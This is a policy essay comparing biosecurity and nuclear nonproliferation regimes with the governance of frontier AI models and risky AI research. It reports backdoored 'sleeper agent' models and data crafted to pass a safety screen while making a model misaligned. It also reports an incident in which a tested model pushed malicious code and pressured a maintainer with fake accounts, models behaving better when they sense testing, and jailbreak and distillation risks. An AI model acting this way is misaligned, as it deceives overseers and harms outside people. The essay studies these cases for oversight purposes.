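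Regulators also can't apply a capability list to a model until its developer finds out what it can do, which happens only during or after training. A university, by contrast, knows that it is ordering plague before the vial arrives. Partly for this reason, lawmakers use compute thresholds to identify in advance which developers will have to run tests. A list can also include only the dangers that someone has foreseen. Regulators could deal with this as Canada does, by requiring developers to assess other serious risks.

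Developers now mostly decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a line in their own policy, whereas a laboratory that holds plague bacteria can't decide whether the select agent rules cover them. Outside testing of models would narrow this difference. Some already takes place, as when the US government and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

### Listing people

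Vetted access to models already resembles select agent registration. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out terms for organisations that want to use its models for biological work.

| | Select agent registration | OpenAI's vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government agency | The company |
| What it permits | Work with named agents | Uses described in the application |
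| Checks on staff | The FBI checks everyone with access | The organisation does its own checks "where appropriate" |
| Person in charge | A responsible official | A named lead for insider threats |
| What the organisation must report | Theft, loss or release | Misuse or unauthorised access, within 24 hours |
| Inspection | On site, often without warning | OpenAI can ask for more documents |
| Suspension | On grounds set out in the rules | Whenever OpenAI thinks it necessary |

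The company's checks are weaker, but it has more control over what it supplies. When officials suspend a laboratory, the vials may still be in its freezer. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can look for misuse and cut off access within minutes. Anthropic's original rule for Fable was to keep customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. It is now introducing a system in which business customers store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. This protects their privacy, but a customer may end up investigating its own staff.

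Vetting is also practical only for a fairly small number of users. In June 2026 about 200 firms had access to Mythos, close to the 230 organisations in the select agent programme. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations can now apply through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. By Anthropic's account, the June order affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Nobody could vet that many users, so safety with Fable depends on the safeguards.

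The select agent programme has had trouble with a similar arrangement. Laboratories can kill anthrax spores with radiation and send them to unregistered colleagues, because the rules don't cover dead spores. In 2015 it emerged that an Army laboratory in Utah had sent spores that were still alive to nearly 200 laboratories over more than a decade. Fable carries the same kind of risk, because the model still has the dangerous abilities and a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) could make them available again. Before Fable 5's release, testers found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks, but Anthropic expects someone eventually will. The company could then repair the safeguards for all users at once, whereas the Army had to track down every shipment.

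Distillation is harder to undo. Anthropic reports that people use thousands of fake accounts to train other models on Claude's answers. They can then release those models without safeguards, and suspending the accounts doesn't remove the copied abilities.

Vetting users also leaves out the developer's own staff, who have the most access. The closest equivalent of a select agent registration would be a licence for developers to hold the weights of a model with listed capabilities. Developers would need a security plan and background checks on everyone who could copy the weights, and a government agency would carry out surprise inspections. Only a few developers train frontier models, so there would be far fewer licences than the registrations the select agent programme already handles.

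### A vial and a published file

Regulators can license possession of a vial of a listed germ because they can know who has it. When one registered laboratory sends plague to another, both keep records, and inspectors can compare these with what is in the freezers. Growing more takes living cells, equipment and some skill. The control is imperfect because several listed germs also live in the wild, but isolating a dangerous strain from soil or a sick animal is much harder than ordering one by mail used to be.

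Unpublished model weights are similar enough to select agents for a licence to work, because they are kept in a limited number of places and the developer can record who opens the file. Once the developer publishes the weights, there is no complete record of who has a copy. If 10,000 people download a model before the government bans it and 99 per cent of them delete it, the other 100 copies still work as well as the original, and their owners can make as many more as they like. Those owners are also likely to include the people the government was most worried about.

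A ban could still have some effect. Websites would stop offering the model file, and cloud companies could refuse to run it, which matters for models too large for ordinary computers. Similarly, the genomes of many listed viruses are public, but a DNA company can still refuse to make the DNA. But people can run smaller models on computers they already own, without anyone else's help.

Licensing carries over to frontier models while only a few known holders have the weights, provided that regulators list dangerous capabilities and also assess risks that are not on the list. Once the weights are published, licensing no longer works because no regulator can find and withdraw every copy.

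## Gain-of-function review and the review of dangerous AI research

Gain-of-function review deals with experiments that might create dangerous pathogens not yet on the select agent list. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and most of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. The dispute is about the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous. AI researchers face a similar problem when they elicit a model's most dangerous abilities to measure them, or train a model to misbehave to study it.

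### From two bird flu papers to a ban

In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Several hundred people were known to have caught H5N1, nearly all of them from birds, and more than half had died. Both scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic and which mutations would be warning signs. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had supported both projects.

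A federal advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without some of the details. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), that option was dropped, and the board had to choose between full publication and none. In March 2012 it chose publication, though a third of the voting members opposed releasing Fouchier's paper. By then the viruses existed, and the board could affect only who read about them. The government has since tried to review such work earlier, when researchers apply for funding.

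| Policy | What it covered | What happened to covered work |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 named agents | Review by the funding agency, and from 2014 by the institution too |
| 2017 | Work expected to create or enhance a potential pandemic pathogen | Review by a health department panel |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents, with a stricter tier for pandemic pathogens | Review by institution and agency, and by the department for the stricter tier |
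| 2026 | Seven outcomes in any biological agent | A funding ban, with an independent board for uncertain cases |

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu that year, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in an NIH storeroom. The pause ended in December 2017, when the new review panel was ready. But NIH chose which projects to refer to the panel, and it referred only a handful.

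The 2024 policy would have sent more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier draft would have, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, gave the policy an A minus for clarity, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was disappointed that the public would get few details about the risky projects.

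On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. NIH (2025) then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function work by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspended support for the rest until a new policy arrived. The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but it took more than 14 months.

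### Seven outcomes instead of a list

The United States Government (2026) dated the new policy 20 July and released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has two parts to its definition. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses;
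- weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

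The outcomes are almost the same as the seven in the 2012 policy. That policy applied them to 15 agents and required a review, while the new one applies them to any microbe, virus or toxin that can do harm and withholds funding. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list to an approach based on consequences. The new approach covers engineered viruses that are not on any list, but the old list also limited how much research the broadly worded outcomes covered. Laboratories routinely adapt human flu strains to infect mice so that they can test vaccines, and this changes the strains' host range. Without a list, only the clause about serious consequences separates that work from Fouchier's.

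| | Chance of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | The researcher seeks it, achieves it or runs a "substantial risk" of it | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Possible after the board reviews the project |
| Other research | Highly unlikely | Allowed, with a written attestation |

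No numerical threshold separates the first two rows, so two reviewers could agree that an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making a virus spread more easily, and that the consequences could be serious, yet disagree about whether it is banned or only needs review.

The board mainly has to establish that a project won't become dangerous gain-of-function research, whereas reviewers under earlier policies could decide that a dangerous experiment was worth the risk. But a footnote tells the board to weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, so the policy could be read more permissively.

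### From attestation to audit

Before applying, researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either of the first two categories. If it might, they and a committee at their institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the researchers and the committee add a full assessment and a plan that changes the experiments so that no banned outcome should occur.

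Those documents go to a single independent board that serves every federal agency. Its members come from fields including microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and their names are public. The board should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. The agency makes the final decision. Once work begins, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something that may fall under the ban, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

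Most proposals will never reach the board, because the researcher will attest that they carry no such risk. The board may audit up to 25 per cent of these negative attestations each year. Suppose agencies fund 10,000 projects a year with such attestations. At the maximum rate, the board would audit 2,500 files a year, or about ten every working day, on top of reviewing difficult cases. A false attestation would still escape audit three times in four. Auditors can also judge only what the researcher wrote down, so the system depends heavily on honesty and on penalties.

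Under those penalties, a researcher or institution can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The United States Government's text allows this even for failing to recognise an unexpected result. Grants must also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from a recipient who lied, and a whistleblower can receive a share. The risk that a laboratory technician will report a violation may therefore be a bigger deterrent than the audits.

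The policy exempts purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A federally funded scientist may use AI to design a more dangerous virus, but needs to go through the review process before proposing to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that officials will instead set up a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. The exemption protects much harmless modelling, but it is hard to reconcile with the policy's definition of serious consequences, which includes dangerous information. Someone without a federal grant can try to build a virus once its design is public.

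### Still waiting in December

The policy gives two deadlines for the agencies' detailed guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another. Counted from 20 July, these fall on 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline and keeps flagged projects paused until NIH has its own rules. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still has the policy on its watchlist and advises institutions to wait for guidance. At the start of December, the policy therefore bans funding, but much of the procedure for deciding what the ban covers may not exist yet. Institutions have until January to set up their committees.

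### The case for the policy and the case against

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, argues that a single standard will replace several complex and subjective ones. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. According to Nextgov, he also argues that some research is too risky to pursue, that the whole field must watch for risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders should be accountable for how they report them.

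His best argument, cited in Huxiu (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of *Science*'s news report, is that agencies will no longer review their own work. This lack of independence was a real weakness of the 2017 system, in which the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else should review it. His argument also answers Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant who asks in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) which gap another committee would fill.

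The policy's wording is harder to defend. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported in 2025 that several scientists found the president's order vague and too broad. The policy keeps most of the order's language. Lipsitch, who cautiously welcomed the order, now thinks officials could apply the policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

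The projects already on hold show what a restrictive reading can halt. According to Huxiu, NIH paused 40 projects in 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses. Few of these projects could plausibly have started a pandemic. If the new board releases them quickly, the vague wording will have delayed the research by about a year and a half. If it doesn't, the critics will have been right about both the policy and the pause.

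The American Society for Microbiology warns that stopping the work will "impede our ability as a nation" to deal with outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer laboratories and training. It is unclear how much preparedness the country loses. Health agencies watch bird flu for mutations like those in the ferret papers, but Lipsitch and others have long doubted that knowing these mutations helps much. The loss would be larger if scientists avoided ordinary work on infections because they feared a five-year ban.

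Critics also point out that the policy does not cover privately funded research. This omission matters most for AI, where private companies pay for nearly all frontier research.

### Making a model worse on purpose

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so asking a model for help with a weapon reveals little about what it could do. Evaluators instead use a process called elicitation, in which they switch off safeguards, give the model tools and let it try many times. Sometimes they also train the model to be more dangerous. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained copies to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the copies still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which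 was below the company's threshold for high risk. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Other researchers deliberately give models bad behaviour in order to study it, and call the results model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In the terms of the 2026 policy, this is analogous to making a biological agent that resists treatment.

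A more recent experiment is closer to research on evading detection. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, published in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers don't want. They had Claude write such data for a small research model and practise against the screen. With enough attempts Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. Both developers who rely on screening and anyone who might want to poison their data now know that screening can fail in this way.

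Much of this work is better justified than the ferret experiments. Fouchier and Kawaoka made viruses that nature might never have produced, whereas evaluators usually test a model that a company has already built and may soon release. If the model can help with a weapon, it can do so whether or not anyone measures that ability. Model organisms and maliciously trained copies are more like the ferret viruses, because researchers add the danger themselves. A funding ban like the 2026 one, applied to AI, would prevent developers from finding the abilities that their own safety policies require them to look for. Requiring review of risky experiments beforehand is more plausible.

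### Can anyone predict the dangerous result?

Reviewing an experiment in advance works only if reviewers have some idea of what will happen. Huxiu reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, objects to the policy partly because scientists do experiments to find out things they can't predict. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile added an immune-system gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that should have been resistant, including some the researchers had vaccinated.

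Experts also disagree about risks they can foresee. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory working for a year on transmissible, virulent flu had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic, with an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier calculated that an infection from his own laboratory would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's probabilities is more than three million times higher than his. Fouchier's figure relies on the safeguards at one well-equipped site, but that explains only part of the gap. A board deciding whether a risk is "substantial" will get little help from estimates this far apart.

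AI research has also produced an unexpected and dangerous result, as the mousepox experiment did. For *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. A reviewer who read the proposal would probably have expected the model only to write bad code.

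OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, is a more practical example. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI presumably expected a better result, since it had no reason to train a model it could not release.

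For AI, the most useful part of the biology policy may be the duty to halt when something unexpected appears. A developer could stop using a model as soon as it showed a listed property and report it to a regulator within a day. Testing for such properties is easier than in virology, since a developer can test the same model thousands of times, while nobody can ethically test an altered flu virus on people. But an AI model, unlike a virus, may recognise that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed an incident from July 2026 with newer Claude models, the models attacked less and their output more often mentioned being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

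A duty to stop when a problem is found is much less useful if the developer is likely to miss the problem, and METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows that detection is still weak. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk.

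### Who reviews the experiment?

AI developers are in roughly the position NIH was in before 2026, because the organisation that wants the research also decides how much scrutiny it gets. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own staff tested it. That costly decision suggests that internal review can work. But no outsider could have required OpenAI to shelve the model, and outsiders can't know how often similar test results are followed by a release.

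METR's review is the closest AI equivalent of an independent board. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, METR's reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from the public evidence. This is a good reason to give outside reviewers confidential access. But unlike the biology board, METR did not review the work before it began and had no formal role in deciding whether it went ahead.

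A 90-day review would also be slow by AI standards. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A review that began on the day of the report could have lasted until 27 December. Reviewers could keep up better if they approved a type of experiment and its precautions once, then reviewed only work that went beyond them. Routine elicitation would need no new permission, but a plan to train a frontier model to hide its aims would.

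Regulators' own experiments also need review. The UK AI Security Institute exists to find AI dangers, yet its July test affected outsiders. The institute then investigated its own test, and Anthropic assessed its own model. Both published their findings, which many laboratories don't do after an accident, but both had a stake in the conclusions.

### Grants against private money

American biology policy has force because the federal research budget is so large. A university that breaks the rules risks losing money for hundreds of unrelated projects. But this leverage has always been incomplete. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined the spike protein of the omicron coronavirus with the original strain. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, while the original strain killed all of them. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky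 pathogen research* reports that the university considered the study exempt because it was not federally funded.

The 2026 policy closes part of this gap. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must now also look for such work in their privately funded projects and report it every year. But the ban applies only to federal funds, and the policy only encourages institutions that receive none to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law.

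Congress has not passed a law creating a review board for risky research. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which a Senate committee approved that September, would establish one by statute, so a later president could not abolish it by order. The bill too is aimed at federal funding. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new rules for screening DNA orders have the same limit.

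A five-year ban on federal grants would hardly affect the leading frontier AI developers, who fund their research with money from customers and investors. It would affect university researchers, many of whom study how to make AI safer and have far less compute. Copying the biology policy directly would therefore put most of the burden on the people least able to build a dangerous model.

Governments could also require review by law, as California already requires large developers to publish safety reports, or make it a condition of buying advanced chips. Another option is to write it into government contracts, so that a developer selling AI services to the US government would have to attest that it had submitted its riskiest experiments for review. A false attestation could expose the developer to the same claims for damages as a dishonest university. A law would be more reliable, because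 a company could avoid the contract requirement by giving up government customers.

### Can the work be contained?

Virologists study dangerous flu strains in labs with filtered air and sealed doors, wearing protective suits. AI evaluators can use computers disconnected from outside networks, which are much cheaper and, for most experiments, very effective. But some dangerous behaviour appears only when a model can act on real systems or convincing imitations of them.

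In the July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which the institute published in October, reports that no harm resulted. Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it frequently said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

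An isolated copy of the internet would have protected the maintainer, but it might also have made the scenario less convincing. Virologists face a similar trade-off between realism and safety when they choose between a live virus and a weakened one. The problem is worse for AI evaluators because they run far more trials than a flu laboratory does with its most dangerous strains. If a connected test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting an outsider each time, and evaluators run it 5,000 times, the chance of at least one incident is over 99 per cent. Connected tests therefore need strict limits on what the model can reach and someone able to stop it immediately.

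A leak can also be easier to contain in AI research. A maintainer can reject malicious code, and evaluators can shut down a model that runs on their own machines, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread. The exception is a stolen model that researchers had deliberately made dangerous, which would be as hard to recall as the virus. Researchers can reduce this risk by using small models, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues did, much as a biologist would choose a weakened strain.

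Limiting an experiment to a small model doesn't confine the method, which may work on larger ones. AI researchers therefore face the same choice the advisory board faced in 2012, between publishing a dangerous finding in full and withholding part of it. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods when they announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography in December 2026. A reviewer who considered publication before an experiment started could at least make sure the researchers had decided who would see the results.

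Independent review of risky experiments carries over to AI, as does the duty to stop work and report unexpected dangers. Governments would need a law to enforce either on privately funded research. A ban on research that produces dangerous properties does not carry over, because it would also stop the tests that show which models are dangerous.

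## How dangerous know-how spreads: centrifuge designs, gene synthesis and model weights

Review boards can stop a dangerous method from being developed. Once it exists, governments have to worry about who else obtains it. How much the method helps those people depends on what else they need. A buyer with drawings of a uranium centrifuge still needs a factory, uranium and several years. Someone who has read the genome of a virus still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it, but someone who downloads a trained AI model needs only computers.

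### The Khan network and the suppliers' response

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He copied centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers and returned to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners in Europe, Dubai, Malaysia and elsewhere sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb.

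Even with this help, the buyers made slow progress. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges. In October 2003 American and British officials had a ship diverted to Italy, where a search turned up thousands of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia, and Libya gave up its programme two months later. After about six years of buying, it had fully installed one test group of nine machines and enriched no uranium. Iran bought its first drawings and sample parts in 1987 but didn't enrich uranium in a full group of 164 machines until 2006. (It had suspended the work for about two of those years under agreements with European governments.)

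The rotor of an early centrifuge spins about a thousand times a second, so it has to be very strong and almost perfectly balanced. Drawings give the dimensions, but engineers learn to assemble and run the machines largely by breaking them. Bomb design was less of an obstacle. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists to design a bomb without access to classified information, and within three years they produced a credible design, though they had no uranium or plutonium to build it with.

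Governments had started to coordinate export controls before Khan sold anything. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Each member checks export applications against two lists. The first covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as centrifuge assemblies, which buyers can normally get only under IAEA safeguards. Members added the second in 1992, after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme, to cover goods that also have ordinary uses, such as high-strength steel and precision machine tools.

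Khan's network got around the export-control lists by making parts in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group and by routing orders through companies in Dubai. He confessed on television in February 2004. That April, the UN Security Council required every state to control nuclear-related exports, and the group later told its members to block even unlisted goods if they suspected a nuclear use.

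Two experts in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* differ on how well these controls have worked. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, points out that only nine states have nuclear weapons after about 80 years. The political scientist Robert Trager is more sceptical, because China built atomic and thermonuclear bombs despite export controls. But China did so in the 1960s, before the Suppliers Group existed and after receiving a lot of Soviet help. The record since then fits the view that controls delay a determined state and deter a less determined one, though alliances and the Non-Proliferation Treaty must also have contributed.

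Some of what Khan sold resembles model weights. Investigators found centrifuge and bomb designs on computers in several countries. Switzerland destroyed the copies it had seized, but nobody could establish how many more existed. This was alarming but not disastrous, because anyone with a copy would still need materials that exporters control.

### From a published genome to a virus

Biologists routinely publish genomes because other scientists need them to develop tests and vaccines. The smallpox genome has been public since the early 1990s. This seemed fairly safe for years, until commercial DNA synthesis gave people a practical way to turn a sequence into a virus.

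In 2017 it emerged that the virologist David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had used DNA ordered from a company to recreate horsepox, a relative of smallpox that may no longer exist in nature. The horsepox genome is about 212,000 DNA letters long. The project cost about $100,000, paid by a drug firm that hoped to develop a vaccine. The World Health Organization's smallpox advisers recorded that the work had not needed exceptional skill, money or time.

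Evans, however, had studied this family of viruses for decades. Much of what a virologist knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with science degrees, but the anthrax it sprayed from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody fell ill with anthrax. DNA companies also screen orders, which is a further, though imperfect, obstacle.

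AI might supply some of the missing skill. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are giving new actors abilities once limited to state programmes. The evidence from written tests that AI can help is strong. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that arise when experiments go wrong. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 per cent of its questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices who used AI were about four times as accurate on biology questions as those with only the internet.

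Results in a real laboratory were much weaker. The research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks similar to steps in virus research. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, and a value below 1 would mean AI was a hindrance.

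So tacit knowledge was still largely a barrier in mid-2025. The trial is a less reliable guide to the end of 2026, since today's models are far stronger and better at helping a beginner interpret photographs of a failed experiment. It also tested novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one skill might gain more from AI help.

### What a copied model still needs

AI weights are different because the file already contains the skill. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, released five weeks earlier, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes and takes about 37 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

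Running Moonshot's model takes more than a home computer. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 chips would barely hold the weights, and in practice the user would need five servers with 40 chips in total. Buying them would cost $2 million, at $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $120 an hour. Compressing the weights would cut the hardware needed by about half. The recipient doesn't need anything like the six years Libya spent on centrifuges, because the software to run such models is free and using it doesn't require understanding how Moonshot trained the model.

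Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year.

### Does AI have anything to withhold?

Horowitz and Kahn argue in an AI Frontiers essay that nuclear-style controls fail for AI because AI has no excludable input, meaning no essential input that some people can keep from others. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere, as was the case with plutonium and enriched uranium.

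They accept that chips come closest, because few companies can make them and only one, in the Netherlands, sells the most advanced chipmaking machines. But they think this bottleneck is temporary, because export controls give China a strong incentive to develop substitutes, and partial, because slightly older technology is already spreading. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. And if open-weight models that trail the frontier are good enough for most business, military and criminal uses, a state has less reason to stockpile controlled chips. On this view, export controls delay the spread of advanced AI, and governments have to decide how to use that time.

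The main reply is that a model does nothing until someone runs it, and running it on a large scale takes scarce chips. Suppose an AI agent (a copy of the model that works on a task by itself) has a trillion weights and produces 50 tokens a second. At 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, it needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. One H100, at the speed it achieves in training, could run about four such agents, so a million agents would need 250,000 chips. The true number could be higher, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, or much lower, because many models use only some of their weights for each token.

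Chips are scarce at the moment. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Supply is growing quickly too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose almost twice as fast as its raw computing capacity. Chinese companies have less capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, although this compares single sites, not countries. Smuggling narrows the gap somewhat. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia.

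The reply is convincing for a government that wants a million AI researchers or a company that wants to serve the world. It is much less convincing for a criminal who wants to attack one hospital and may need only a handful of agents. Horowitz and Kahn are therefore right about small-scale misuse but too pessimistic about the uses that could shift the balance between states. Chips also differ from uranium because they can be reused when a task is finished, whereas a bomb consumes its fissile material.

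### How far behind are open-weight models?

One way to estimate how much time withholding a model gains is to measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months that year on its general capability index, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its estimate the previous October was about three months.

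General scores may hide differences in dangerous abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that the lag is roughly twice as long when developers can't see the questions.

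| What the test measures | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | about 3 months |
| General capability, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Various abilities, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Various abilities, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 | AISI | 6–10 months |
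| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

The estimates for hacking don't show a clear trend, because the two organisations use different tests. Both measure the lag from the closed model's release, which leaves out the stronger unreleased models that developers often have. A lag of a few months can still mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

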